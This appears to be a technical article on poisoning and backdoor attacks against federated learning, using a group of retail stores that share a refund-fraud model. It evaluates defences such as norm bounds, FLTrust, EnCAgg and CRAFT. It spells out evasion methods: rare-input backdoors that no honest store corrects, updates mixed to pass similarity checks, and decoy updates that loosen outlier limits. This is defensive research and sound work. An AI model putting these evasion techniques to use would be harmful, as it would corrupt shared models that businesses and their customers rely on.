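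They also assume that the attacker sees every honest update before sending its own, which a franchisee normally couldn't do. But the attack on the norm bound doesn't use this information, because scaling an update to the bound requires knowing only the bound. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that their attacker knows the bound. Knowledge of the honest updates therefore explains little of the disagreement about norm bounds, although it matters a great deal for defences that compare updates with one another.

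### One store pulls as hard as 500 phones

The difference in scale explains much more. One node in a group of 20 has a weight of 1/20 in every round. One phone among 10,000 takes part only when the coordinator selects it. If the coordinator samples 50 phones per round, a given phone takes part in 50/10,000 of the rounds and has a weight of 1/50 in those, so its average weight is

$$\frac{50}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{50} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

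The sample size cancels out. The store's average pull is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1/20}{1/10{,}000} = 500$$

With a norm bound of 2, the phone moves the shared model by an average of 0.0002 per round, compared with 0.1 for the store. To move the model a distance of 5, the phone needs 25,000 rounds and the store needs 50. The phone's attack is also harder to sustain, because about 200 honest rounds pass between its malicious updates.

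The result at 1% therefore does not apply to a group of 20, where a single compromised node is already 5%. The nearest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested is 10%, or two nodes out of 20. At that share, attacks did real damage despite the norm bound, though on the FEMNIST characters they did more damage against the trimmed mean. Even in that test, the coordinator sampled a fresh set of nodes each round. The researchers did not test model poisoning among organisations, which they consider impractical.

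### Honest training pushes back against some attacks

The attacker's goal matters as much as the group's size. An untargeted attack raises the error on ordinary records, which every honest store has, so the honest updates push in the opposite direction. In the running example, the 19 honest nodes together move the model by 0.44 to 1.9 per round, so an attacker limited to 0.1 can cancel between 5% and 23% of that movement. Training slows down, but it still goes the right way. (Forecasts are a partial exception, since even a small constant bias costs money.)

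Honest updates don't oppose a backdoor in this way if no honest store has records that reveal it. Simple arithmetic shows how much this changes. Let $b_t$ be the distance the model has moved towards the backdoor after $t$ rounds. In each round, the attacker adds at most $pC$, its weight times the norm bound, and honest training undoes a fraction $r$ of the progress so far:

$$b_{t+1} = (1 - r)\,b_t + pC$$

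Progress levels off at $pC/r$. If the backdoor needs a distance $D$, the attack can succeed only if

$$pC > rD$$

Suppose $D$ is 5 and $pC$ is 0.1. If honest training undoes none of the attacker's progress, the attacker succeeds in 50 rounds. If it undoes 1% of the progress per round, the attacker needs 69 rounds. At 3%, the model never gets further than 3.3 and the backdoor fails. For the single phone, with its average push of 0.0002, undoing 0.004% per round is enough to stop the backdoor. These numbers are illustrative, and real training does not move in a straight line.

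A size limit therefore works when the attacker's share is small or the resistance is strong. A store group can reduce the attacker's share only by recruiting more stores, and the attacker chooses a backdoor that meets as little resistance as possible.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that a norm bound is enough applies only to untargeted poisoning. They note in an appendix that falsifying labels alone can plant a backdoor despite modern defences, but has no effect as an untargeted attack, even on an undefended system.

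### Rare inputs that no honest node corrects

In *Attack of the Tails*, the work behind that remark, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) looked for backdoors that honest training would not undo. They chose natural but rare inputs, which they call edge cases. An input $x$ is an edge case if its probability in the ordinary data is at most some small number $p$. One attack made an image model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Another made a model that reads handwritten digits mistake 7s from old Swedish church records for 1s, and a third made a text model rate favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

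Their strongest attacker controlled its training software. It trained on a mix of edge cases and ordinary examples and, like Sun and colleagues' attacker, kept pulling the parameters back so that the finished update was already within the size limit.

Wang and colleagues report that this attack got past all five defences they tried, including norm bounds of 2 for pictures and 1.5 for tweets, although the attacker took part in only one round in ten. Even plain data poisoning got past the norm bound. Clipping slowed the attack, but the attacker could still plant the backdoor a little at a time. The attack was also slower when the attacker took part less often, down to one round in 100, but it still worked if training went on long enough. The paper shows most of its success rates only as graphs.

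To test whether rarity was the reason, Wang and colleagues gave some honest nodes the same edge cases with correct labels. The attack weakened as honest nodes held a larger share of these examples, but it was still fairly strong when they held half.

The refund backdoor in the running example is an edge case almost by design, because a franchisee could choose a combination that no other store has recorded, such as a discontinued kettle and a refund of exactly €37.10. The other 19 stores would then have no examples to correct the backdoor with. The group could add correctly labelled refunds for rarely sold products to the data of several trusted stores. This should increase resistance to the backdoor, but the group can't cover every combination of product and amount.

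The size of the model matters too. Wang and colleagues found that backdoors were easier to plant in larger networks than in smaller ones. Shrinking the network for protection has a serious drawback, though, because it also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### How small a change can carry a backdoor

Wang and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the parameters have to move. Their theorem starts from a well-known weakness of neural networks, that a tiny, well-chosen change to an input can flip the model's answer. Suppose a change of at most $\varepsilon$ would do this for each of the attacker's $m$ chosen inputs. Then, under certain conditions, the attacker can plant the backdoor by changing a single layer's weights from $W$ to $W'$, where

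$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

The number $\rho$ measures how distinct that layer's inputs are across examples. It is the smallest singular value of the matrix of those inputs, and it is close to zero when one example's input is nearly a linear combination of the others. The proof works by leaving the layer's output unchanged for ordinary examples while giving each backdoor input the output that its slightly altered version would have produced.

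For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $m = 4$ and $\rho = 2$, the necessary change is at most 0.5. One store in 20 with a norm bound of 2 could make that change in five rounds if nothing opposed it.

The theorem explains why a short update can carry a backdoor, but a retailer can't use it to set a bound. It applies only when the layer has at least as many inputs as there are examples, a condition that a fraud model trained on hundreds of thousands of refunds would not meet. It also proves only that a suitable change exists, not that an attacker could find it through ordinary training. A companion result gives a minimum size for the change in the same construction. This minimum grows as backdoor inputs become more similar to ordinary ones, which gives an attacker another reason to choose unusual inputs.

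### Why a bound of 3 worked for Sun and colleagues

Sun and colleagues saw a bound succeed, but the size of the attacker's share cannot explain why. It was 3.3% in every round, close to the 5% in *Hammer and Anvil*.

Two other differences probably explain most of it. Their bound was tight compared with the norms of honest updates, and honest training counteracted the backdoor because honest nodes could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s. In the inequality above, a push of 0.1 per round failed and 0.17 succeeded, which would put $rD$ for this backdoor between the two.

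Wang and colleagues used the same number of nodes for their digit experiment and a tighter bound of 2. Their attacker joined only one round in ten, so it could push the model by an average of about 0.01 per round, about a tenth of the push that failed under Sun and colleagues' bound. But no honest node had the Swedish 7s, and the backdoor succeeded. The two experiments trained their models differently, so the norms are not strictly comparable, but a difference this large suggests that the choice of backdoor matters more than moderate changes in the bound.

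The type of model may also have helped. Sun and colleagues trained a model to read digits, while Fenaux and colleagues used ResNet18, a much larger network, on colour pictures. When Fenaux and colleagues switched to digits and a small network, breaking one of the defences they tested took eight attackers instead of two. They think a simple task and fewer parameters make a backdoor harder to hide.

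Naseri and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10 is harder to reconcile with *Hammer and Anvil*, since a bound alone cut their backdoor's success rate to 26%. A difference in triggers is a plausible explanation. Honest nodes could well have had pictures of the red cars that Naseri and colleagues' attacker wanted misread. *Hammer and Anvil* doesn't specify the trigger in its main comparison, but if it was an artificial pattern added to the picture, as in other tests in the paper, no honest picture would have contained it. Nobody appears to have checked this explanation by running both backdoors under the same bound.

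### Large deviations, small deviations and the gap between them

Fenaux and colleagues offer a general account of why single defences fail. They describe an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average update that honest nodes would send and the average update from malicious ones:

$$\delta = \lVert \bar{\Delta}_{\text{honest}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{malicious}} \rVert$$

Norm bounds, robust averages and outlier checks work best when $\delta$ is large. They discard an update that lies far from the rest or limit its influence. Fenaux and colleagues call these defences the anvil and fine-tuning the hammer. Fine-tuning repairs the combined model by training it a little further on clean data. It works best when $\delta$ is small, because a weakly planted backdoor disappears before the extra training has changed much else. The coordinator would have to alter the model so much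 to remove a deeply planted backdoor that ordinary accuracy would suffer.

Suppose, for illustration, that an outlier check stops every attack with a deviation above 1.5, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with a deviation below 0.6. An attacker can succeed with a deviation of 1.4 if facing only the outlier check, or 2 if facing only fine-tuning. Against both defences, the attacker can still succeed with a deviation between 0.6 and 1.5. If better fine-tuning could remove every backdoor with a deviation up to 1.6, this gap would close. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences closes the gap, but they offer experiments, not a proof.

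The account explains why adding a second defence of the same kind often helps little. But it reduces an attack to one distance, and the results on rare inputs show that two updates with the same deviation can differ greatly in how well the backdoor survives. It also covers only a single round. A norm bound can keep $\delta$ small in every round while the total change grows, and fine-tuning at the end has to undo that total.

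### Fine-tuning on 2,000 clean pictures

The repair step requires a reference set, a small collection of trusted data that the coordinator holds. In the experiments, this set contained 2,000 pictures, or 4% of the training data, which was slightly less than one node had. Larger sets barely improved the results.

Fenaux and colleagues adapted an existing method, super-fine-tuning, which starts with very large training steps. These steps often destroyed federated models, so the team capped the size of each step. They trained for 100 passes through the reference set. A coordinator can't measure the success rate of a backdoor it doesn't know about, so it needs another way to decide when to stop. Keeping the version with the highest ordinary accuracy worked as well as choosing with full knowledge of the backdoor.

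Fine-tuning alone failed against one attacker, which enlarged its updates and reached a success rate of 87%. The next table shows the results when the coordinator combined fine-tuning with other defences. Median of means averages the updates in small random groups and takes the median of the group averages. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. FLAME discards updates with unusual directions, clips the rest to the median norm and adds noise. Multi-Metrics keeps the 30% of updates that differ least from the others by three measures.

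| Defence | Attackers needed to break it alone, of 20 | Attackers needed with fine-tuning | Attack success rate with fine-tuning | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | 1 | 4 | 68% (4 attackers) | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 85% (2 attackers) | 79.1% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 27% (8 attackers) | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 14% (8 attackers) | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 36% (8 attackers) | 79.6% |

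A norm bound with fine-tuning withstood up to three attackers. That is an improvement for a group worried about one compromised store, but a franchisee who owns four of the 20 stores could still defeat it. The three combinations that withstood eight attackers all discard suspicious updates. Attackers could still defeat the norm bound and the median of means, which let every update have some influence.

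The same three combinations also limited attack success rates to 13–38% when the nodes' data differed considerably, and to 12–37% on handwritten digits. Older attacks that do not adapt to the defence mostly achieved only 3–4%, even with eight attackers.

### How far to trust the combined defence

Fenaux and colleagues call the three best combinations undefeated, but this depends on their 50% threshold. A 36% success rate would be enough for a refund fraudster who can try again.

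They also call the loss of accuracy minimal. With eight attackers, the undefended model had an ordinary accuracy of 84.6%, and the three combinations scored 5 to 10 points lower. When the nodes' data differed, the combinations' accuracy was only 70% to 74%. Most retailers would notice such a loss in a fraud model every day, even if no attack ever came.

The attacks on each combined pair of defences were designed against the first defence alone. Fenaux and colleagues argue that these are also the best attacks on the pair, since in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation that the first defence allows. This follows only if deviation alone determines whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. A more demanding test of the claim would have the attacker search among updates of equal deviation for one that fine-tuning barely affects, for example by simulating the fine-tuning on its own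 data.

Backdoors on rare inputs are another untested case. Wang and colleagues point out that repairing a model with clean data requires data that represent all the nodes. A reference set from company-owned stores would probably contain no refunds for the discontinued kettle, so fine-tuning on that set might leave the kettle backdoor in place.

A reference set of 2,000 records is also rather small for detecting fraud. If 0.2% of refunds are fraudulent, as in the earlier example, it would contain about four frauds. One hundred passes through the set could teach the model to recognise those four and forget the rest. A retailer would have to add many more confirmed frauds, and someone would have to verify their labels. All the experiments used images, and Fenaux and colleagues call for tests on other kinds of data.

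### What a certified guarantee promises

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, designed a system that gives each prediction a certificate, stating that a sufficiently small backdoor could not have changed the answer. The coordinator works in four steps:

1. After combining the updates, it clips the parameters of the whole shared model, instead of clipping each update.
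2. It adds random noise to the clipped parameters and sends the noisy model to the nodes for the next round.
3. When training ends, it makes many copies of the final model, each with different noise, and lets them vote on every input.
4. If the leading answer is far enough ahead of the runner-up, it calculates how large a backdoor the result could withstand. Otherwise, it gives no certified answer.

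The guarantee holds because a small change to the training data changes the final model only slightly, and the noise blurs that difference enough that it cannot overturn a clear majority. The size of change the certificate covers depends on factors including the number of attackers, the share of their records they poison and the number of training rounds.

The certificate covers a much weaker attacker than the one in the running example. Xie and colleagues assume that each malicious node attacks only once, that all of them attack in the same round, and that they produce their updates by training on altered records and then scaling up the result. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a franchisee who edits the update freely or attacks every week.

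The protection also lowers accuracy considerably. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 nodes, CRFL had an accuracy of 64.1%, while plain averaging and a norm bound both had 86.6%. Another certified method, which trains hundreds of separate shared models and combines their predictions by vote, reached 74.2%. A retail group using CRFL might therefore lose more accuracy in normal operation than it would lose to many untargeted attacks, and it would still have no guarantee against a store that takes part in every round.

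## Checking each update before it counts

A norm bound limits how far an update can move the shared model, but an update within the bound can still move it in the wrong direction or carry part of a backdoor. Update validation covers the other checks a coordinator can make on a single update before averaging it. The checks that take the least work should come first. Verifying a signature takes milliseconds, while testing an update on thousands of refunds requires someone to collect labelled data. All of these checks require the coordinator to see individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

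### Sender, model version and format

Each store should hold its own private key and sign its update together with its name, the round number and a fingerprint of the shared model it started from. The coordinator verifies the signature and accepts only one update per store per round. An outsider then cannot pose as a store, alter an update in transit or resend an old one.

Signatures also stop attacks that depend on fake participants. *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called MPAF, in which fake nodes with no data of their own all pull the shared model towards a bad one. A franchisor that issues a key to each store can reject updates from these nodes because they have no valid key.

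The fingerprint can catch an accidental fault, in which a store that missed a round trains from last week's model. The store's update then repeats corrections that the shared model already contains, so the coordinator should refuse it and ask the store to train again.

The format check confirms that every layer has the right number of entries and that all of them are finite. Stores should also send updates in a file format that can hold only numbers. A file in Python's widely used pickle format can run code on the machine that opens it, so a malicious store could use one to attack the coordinator directly.

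These checks don't stop a poisoned update signed with a store's genuine key, whether by the franchisee or by malware that can read the key, but they do record which store sent the update.

### Direction against a trusted update

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the coordinator a small reference set of clean data. In each round, the coordinator trains the shared model on this set just as a store would, which produces a trusted update $\Delta_0$. It then gives the update from store $k$ a trust score:

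$$s_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert\,\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. The coordinator rescales every update to the norm of the trusted one and averages them, weighted by their scores:

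$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k} \sum_k s_k\, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\, \Delta_k$$

If the trusted update is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, the oversized update $(6,\ 8)$ scores 1 but is scaled down to $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. The reversed update $(-0.6,\ -0.8)$ scores 0 and is excluded. An honest update of $(1.2,\ -0.5)$ scores only 0.25.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five image datasets and one dataset of smartphone motion readings, using fewer than 100 reference examples. They also designed an attack against FLTrust in which the attacker knew every honest update and the trusted one. When this attacker controlled 60% of the nodes, the model misread 4% of handwritten digits, the same as plain averaging without an attack.

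A later test was less favourable to FLTrust. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained on the CIFAR-10 pictures with 20 nodes, two of them attackers. FLTrust's accuracy was 81% without an attack, but 56% and 53% under two attacks that keep poisoned updates close to honest ones.

A backdoor attacker can also score well by mixing the trusted direction with another one. In the running example, let the trusted update have a norm of 2 and let each of the 19 honest stores score 0.5. The attacker sends an update halfway between the trusted direction and a backdoor direction at right angles to it. This update scores 0.71, more than any honest store's, and receives 6.9% of the total weight. It moves the model towards the backdoor by

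$$0.069 \times 2 \times 0.71 \approx 0.098$$

per round. A plain norm bound of 2 would have allowed 0.1. FLTrust blocks updates that reverse training, but it barely slows a backdoor whose direction is unrelated to anything in the reference set.

FLTrust can also give honest stores too little weight. If the ski shop's update scores 0.05 while the other 19 stores' updates score 0.5, the ski shop gets 0.5% of the weight instead of an equal share of 5%. Cao and colleagues prove that FLTrust limits the damage from any number of attackers, but their proof assumes that every node's data and the reference set come from the same distribution, and that the error function has a single minimum, which is generally not true of neural networks.

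Some systems turn the comparison into a yes-or-no decision. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe a rule called Balance, which accepts an update if

$$\lVert \Delta_0 - \Delta_k \rVert \le \phi\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert$$

where $t$ is the current round, $T$ is the last one, and the coordinator chooses $\phi$ and $\kappa$. If both are 1, an update with the same norm as the trusted one needs a cosine of at least 0.5 at the start of training and 0.93 at the end. Few stores with unusual customers would pass by then. A group that retrains every week also has no last round to put into the formula.

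### Performance on a reference set

The coordinator can also test the shared model on the reference set with and without an update, and reject the update if it makes the results worse. RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", works this way. It catches label errors, faults and crude attacks, as long as the reference set contains records that they affect.

The comparison is more sensitive if the coordinator adds the whole update to the shared model instead of the 5% of it that would count in the average. Even then, an attacker who spreads a backdoor over 50 rounds sends only a small part of it in each round. The coordinator should therefore compare fraud scores as well as decisions, because the scores for the attacked refunds start to fall before any refund crosses the threshold.

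With very little reference data, accuracy is a coarse measure. On ten pictures it can only change in steps of 10 percentage points. Wu and colleagues' method, FedGraM, instead looks at how well each node's model separates the classes:

1. The coordinator keeps one example of each class and runs all of them through the node's model.
2. It takes the embedding of each example, the list of numbers that the model computes just before its final decision, and scales it to length 1.
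3. It computes the cosine between every pair of embeddings and arranges the cosines in a table, called a Gram matrix.
4. It computes the norm of the table. A large norm means that the model confuses the classes.
5. It discards the 30% of models with the largest norms and averages the rest.

The main experiments used only image data and 500 nodes, 50 of which took part in each round. With 10% of the nodes compromised, FedGraM reached 72% to 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three attacks. RONI was slightly better under one attack and about 5 and 8 points worse under the other two. These accuracies, too, are the highest reached in any round.

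FedGraM is a poor match for a fraud model. With only two classes, the table contains one informative number, the cosine $c$ between one genuine and one fraudulent refund, and the table's norm is $\sqrt{2 + 2c^2}$. Two records would therefore decide which stores' updates count. In a group of 20, FedGraM would also reject six stores' updates every week, even with no attacker. It cannot check a forecasting model, because forecasts have no classes.

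In *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the coordinator scores each update on its deviation from a reference model and also on whether the resulting model treats groups of people, such as men and women, differently. One measure of this is the difference in recall between two groups, which a retailer could apply to types of fraud. Suppose recall is 80% for every type of fraud, and a backdoor cuts it to 20% for gift-card fraud, which makes up 15 of 400 frauds. Overall recall falls by only about 2 points, but the gap between gift-card fraud and other fraud grows to 60 points.

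GuardFed also enlarges a small reference set with synthetic records. This may help with common patterns, but a generator trained on past fraud probably won't produce a pattern that nobody has recorded.

### How many frauds a reference set needs

A reference set can look large and still contain almost no useful test cases. If the group picks 50,000 transactions at random and 0.2% of them are fraudulent, the set holds 100 frauds. Now suppose a backdoor affects a pattern that makes up 1% of fraud. The set has one expected test case, and the chance that it has none is

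$$(1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The chance of exactly one case is also about 37%. One missed fraud would prove little, since even the clean model in the earlier example misses one in five.

If a pattern makes up a share $q$ of fraud, a random set needs about $3/q$ frauds to have a 95% chance of containing at least one case of it. With $q = 1\%$, that means 300 frauds, or 150,000 transactions.

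The number of test cases needed depends on the attack. If a backdoor lets every fraud of one type through, three cases are enough for a strong warning, because a model that normally catches 80% would miss all three only 0.8% of the time. To detect a fall in recall from 80% to 60% roughly four times in five, with a false alarm in about one test in 20, the coordinator needs about 30 cases. A random set would need 3,000 frauds to contain 30 cases of the 1% pattern, which means 1.5 million transactions, or 15 months of the invented group's refunds.

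Choosing frauds by segment is far more efficient. The group could define ten segments, such as gift cards, electronics and refunds without a receipt, and collect 30 confirmed frauds for each. This takes 300 frauds instead of 3,000. Because the set no longer has the same mix as real fraud, the group has to weight the results to estimate overall recall:

$$R = \sum_j f_j R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the recall in segment $j$ and $f_j$ is that segment's share of real fraud. The set also needs genuine refunds from every segment, to show whether an update makes the model block honest customers, but these are easy to find.

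Confirmed frauds are scarce. If the group has only 400, a reference set of 300 leaves only 100 for training, because the coordinator should not train and test on the same records. Some segments may also be too small. In the gift-card example, one store held 11 of the 15 cases. If that store is the attacker, its labels are useless for testing, and the remaining four cases could reveal a complete failure on gift cards but not a partial one. Someone outside the store should verify every label in the set.

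More segments give better coverage but more false alarms. With ten segments and 20 stores, the group would run 200 tests a week, and a false alarm rate of one in 20 would produce ten false alarms a week on average. The group would need a stricter alarm level, which requires more cases per segment.

No list of segments covers every backdoor. Twenty product types, ten price bands and three payment methods make 600 combinations, and testing each on 30 frauds would take 18,000 frauds. The refund for a discontinued kettle at exactly €37.10 is narrower than any of these combinations. The group could test some rare combinations by changing the product and amount in confirmed frauds, but it should spend most of its effort on the segments where a backdoor would cost the most.

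Coverage also mattered in the FedGraM experiments. When the reference set contained only half of the classes, the method no longer withstood one of the attacks on any of the three datasets. Wu and colleagues suggest that nodes could contribute examples to a shared public set. A retail group should avoid this, because a compromised store could supply false examples and train its update to perform well on the rest of the set. The group should keep the reference set secret and regularly replace part of it as products and frauds change.

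### Comparing a store with the other stores

If the coordinator has no reference data, it can look for updates that differ from the rest. FLAME, which Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues published in 2022, groups updates by direction and discards those outside the main group. This catches a few nodes whose updates point in an unusual direction. It requires most nodes to be honest and to send similar updates, and it fails when the attacker's updates stay close to theirs. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, two attackers among 20 nodes defeated FLAME.

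Attackers who control several stores can also interfere with the comparison itself, and Yue and colleagues warn that some of these stores may send decoys to help the others. For example, a coordinator might measure each update's distance from a typical one and refuse any that is more than two standard deviations above the mean. If the distances from 20 honest stores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 1.4. If one compromised store then sends a decoy at distance 10 and another sends the real attack at distance 5, the limit rises above 5, so the coordinator refuses the decoy but accepts the attack. These two updates would barely change a limit based on the median.

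Zhang and colleagues' method, EnCAgg, requires a few nodes that are certainly honest. A franchisor might use company-owned stores for this, provided their computers are secure. The method has five steps:

1. The coordinator finds the two directions in which the updates differ most and plots each update as a point on that plane.
2. It sets a search radius equal to one of the shorter distances between known honest nodes.
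3. It groups points that have enough neighbours within the radius, and identifies the honest group with the help of the known nodes. It then removes any member more than three radii from all of them.
4. It generates artificial points around the edge of this group, which can connect honest stores that lie just outside it.
5. It groups the points again and averages the real updates in the honest group.

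EnCAgg uses known nodes to identify the honest group, so it does not need most nodes to be honest. On CIFAR-10 with 20 nodes, its accuracy was 81% to 82% with two attackers and 80% to 82% with 12. Plain averaging without an attack reached 82%. The attackers could behave honestly in some rounds. In a news recommendation test with 50 nodes, 60% of them compromised, AUC, a measure of ranking quality, fell from 65.2% to between 62.9% and 64.0%.

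The weak point is the plane, which shows only two directions. A model with 10,000 parameters has 9,998 others, so an attacker can stay close to the honest stores on the plane and hide the poison in the directions the plot leaves out.

*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) compares updates by how they respond to lossy compression, which makes a file smaller by discarding detail. In its method, CRAFT, the coordinator compresses and restores each update, then records five numbers. Two measure the error from compression, and the others measure the change in direction, the change in the number of near-zero entries and the reduction in file size. Poisoned updates can have ordinary norms and directions but still compress differently from honest ones.

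The coordinator then finds the tightest region that contains more than half of the nodes and gives each node the weight

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (2d)^4}$$

where $d$ is the node's distance from the centre, measured in radii of that region. A node halfway to the edge has a weight of 1/2, a node on the edge has 1/17, and one twice as far out has 1/257. By construction, eight or nine of 20 stores lie outside the region even if all 20 are honest, so each of them counts for less than 1/17 of a store at the centre.

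That does little harm when all nodes have similar data, as they did in the main tests, which used 25 nodes with nine attackers, six untargeted attacks and three datasets. CRAFT had the highest accuracy of seven methods in seven of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. On the Purchase shopping records, the data closest to retail, it never came first but was only 0.6 to 1.6 points behind. Its strongest competitor there must be given the number of attackers.

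The signal weakened when Shome and Eiers made the nodes' data more different, and the attackers' combined weight under one attack rose from 0.28% to 1.21%. That is still far below their 36% share of the nodes, but it doesn't measure how much influence honest nodes with unusual data lost. The study excludes backdoor attacks.

### Comparing updates with past behaviour

The ski shop differs from other stores every week, but it may differ in much the same way each time. FLDetector (2022) relies on this consistency. It predicts a node's next update from its previous one and the recent change in the shared model, and flags nodes whose updates repeatedly miss the prediction. This approach suits a fixed group of 20 stores better than millions of phones.

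A store's history is misleading when its customers really change. A promotion or the start of the ski season can break an honest store's pattern, and a new store has no history. An attacker who behaves consistently from the first round may pass the check. Shome and Eiers include one such attack, PoisonedFL, in their tests of CRAFT.

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GSHIELD*, learn what is normal for the whole group. Their system, GShield, starts with 5, 10 or 15 rounds that it assumes are free of attackers. It compares the parts of the updates that affect the model's final layer, splits the nodes into two clusters by similarity, and treats the larger, denser cluster as honest. From that cluster it computes the average similarity $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. In later rounds, it refuses an update with similarity $s$ if

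$$\frac{|s - \mu|}{\sigma} > z$$

where $z$ is a limit that the coordinator chooses.

Sameera and colleagues tested GShield with 50 nodes, half of which contributed to each round. Between 5% and 25% of the nodes relabelled one class as another. Two of the four datasets contained network traffic records, which resemble a fraud table more than pictures do. The next table shows recall on the attacked class with 25% of the nodes compromised and five attack-free rounds at the start. The last column covers FLAME, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean.

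| Data | GShield | Other four defences |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 77% | below 0.3% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 84% | 53–60% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) | 92% | 81–89% |
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 98% | 85–87% |

The result in the first row looks very strong but needs caution. On the same dataset, the other defences had a recall of only 15% to 36% with 5% of the nodes compromised, but 60% to 80% with 10%. More attackers should not do less damage, and the paper doesn't explain this. In its abstract, the paper also claims an improvement of 43% to 65%, which matches one row of the results, but the text and the table attribute that row to different datasets.

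GShield also depends heavily on its opening rounds, so the group should run them on trusted machines, as with the trial rounds for a norm bound. A baseline learned in spring may flag honest stores in December, so the group would have to relearn it.

### Letting other stores test the update

A coordinator may lack the records that would reveal an attack, but another node may have them. In FLShield, nodes test candidate models on their own data and report how the error changes for each class. Each candidate combines several updates, so testers do not see another node's update directly. This allows testing on real data that the coordinator could never collect, but every node has to do extra work in every round.

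Compromised testers can lie about their results, so the coordinator has to decide how many testers must report a problem before it refuses an update. A majority vote protects against liars but overlooks rare fraud. If only two of 19 testers have any gift-card fraud, the other 17 may truthfully report no problem and outvote them. If one report is enough to refuse an update, a single compromised store can block every honest one. A sensible middle ground is to have someone investigate when a few testers report problems with the same class, and to record how many relevant cases each tester had. The coordinator should ignore a report of "no change" from a store with no gift-card fraud when checking that class.

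### Which checks faced an attacker who knew them

Any check looks good against an attacker who ignores it. The table lists the strongest test of each method by its own developers.

| Method | Data in all tests | Attacker who knew the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Pictures, phone motion readings | Yes | 4% error on digits with 60% attackers |
| FedGraM | Pictures only | Yes | CIFAR-10 accuracy of 22%, or 72% with a trimmed mean added |
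| EnCAgg | Pictures, news recommendation | Yes | 95% accuracy with 60% attackers, against 73% for plain averaging |
| CRAFT | Pictures, shopping records | Partly | Attackers' weight stayed below their 36% share |
| GShield | Pictures, network traffic | No | None |

The attackers got past FedGraM by training their models to spread all embeddings as far apart as possible, without learning to classify anything. FedGraM rated these useless models as good, but they differed so much from honest nodes' models that a trimmed mean could remove most of their influence. Each defence covered the other's weakness, much as in Fenaux and colleagues' combinations.

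EnCAgg's attacker used the hidden directions described above. The paper does not name the dataset, but it was almost certainly the MNIST digits, because the accuracies are too high for CIFAR-10. When 10% of the nodes were attackers, even plain averaging kept 95% accuracy, which suggests the attack was weak at the tested share closest to one or two stores in 20.

Against CRAFT, the attacker could only adjust the strength of one existing attack, which reverses honest updates. A more determined attacker would search for an update that compresses like an honest one.

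All of these adaptive attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy. None tried to plant a backdoor while passing the check, as a refund fraudster would. Yue and colleagues argue that every existing defence has its own weakness, and propose a coordinator that switches among several defences as conditions change. They then designed an attack that did 5% to 15% more damage than earlier ones and still worked against this stronger defence.

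### Honest stores that look like attackers

PA-CFL flagged six honest sales regions out of 14. A store group should expect similar false alarms, mostly on the same few stores.

Suppose the group has 16 ordinary stores and four seasonal ones, and the coordinator measures how similar each update is to a trusted one. Suppose also that similarity averages 0.6 for ordinary stores and 0.3 for seasonal stores, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The coordinator rejects any update more than two standard deviations below the average.

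| | One limit for all stores | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for ordinary stores | 0.23 | 0.4 |
| Limit for seasonal stores | 0.23 | 0.1 |
| False alarms a year, 16 ordinary stores | fewer than 1 | 19 |
| False alarms a year, 4 seasonal stores | 49 | 5 |

With a single limit, the coordinator rejects nearly a quarter of the honest updates from seasonal stores and almost none from the other stores, so the shared model gradually loses what it learned about seasonal trade. Separate limits halve the total number of false alarms and spread them evenly between the two groups. They also check the ordinary stores more strictly.

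The looser limit itself gives an attacker little extra freedom. An update with a cosine of at least $c$ to the trusted one can have up to $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ of its length perpendicular to it. That is 97% at a limit of 0.23 and 99.5% at 0.1, so neither limit restrains a backdoor much.

The risk is larger in small groups if the coordinator calculates the limit from recent updates, because one compromised store in a group of four provides a quarter of the data. If that store always sent updates with a similarity of −0.2, it would lower the group's average to 0.175 and raise the standard deviation to about 0.23. The limit would fall to −0.29, and the coordinator would accept updates that work against training. Calculating the limit from trusted stores, or never letting it fall below zero, would prevent this.

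An attacker might also try to join the group with the looser limit. The franchisor should therefore assign stores to groups by facts it can verify, such as location, floor space and product range. If it grouped stores by their updates, an attacker could choose its group by changing the update it sends.

### Refusing, down-weighting or holding for review

It is right to refuse an update that has an invalid signature, the wrong model version or undefined numbers. Such an update is unusable as it stands, and an honest store can send a new one. Refusal is less suitable for a borderline similarity score, because a store just below the limit loses all its influence while one just above it loses none.

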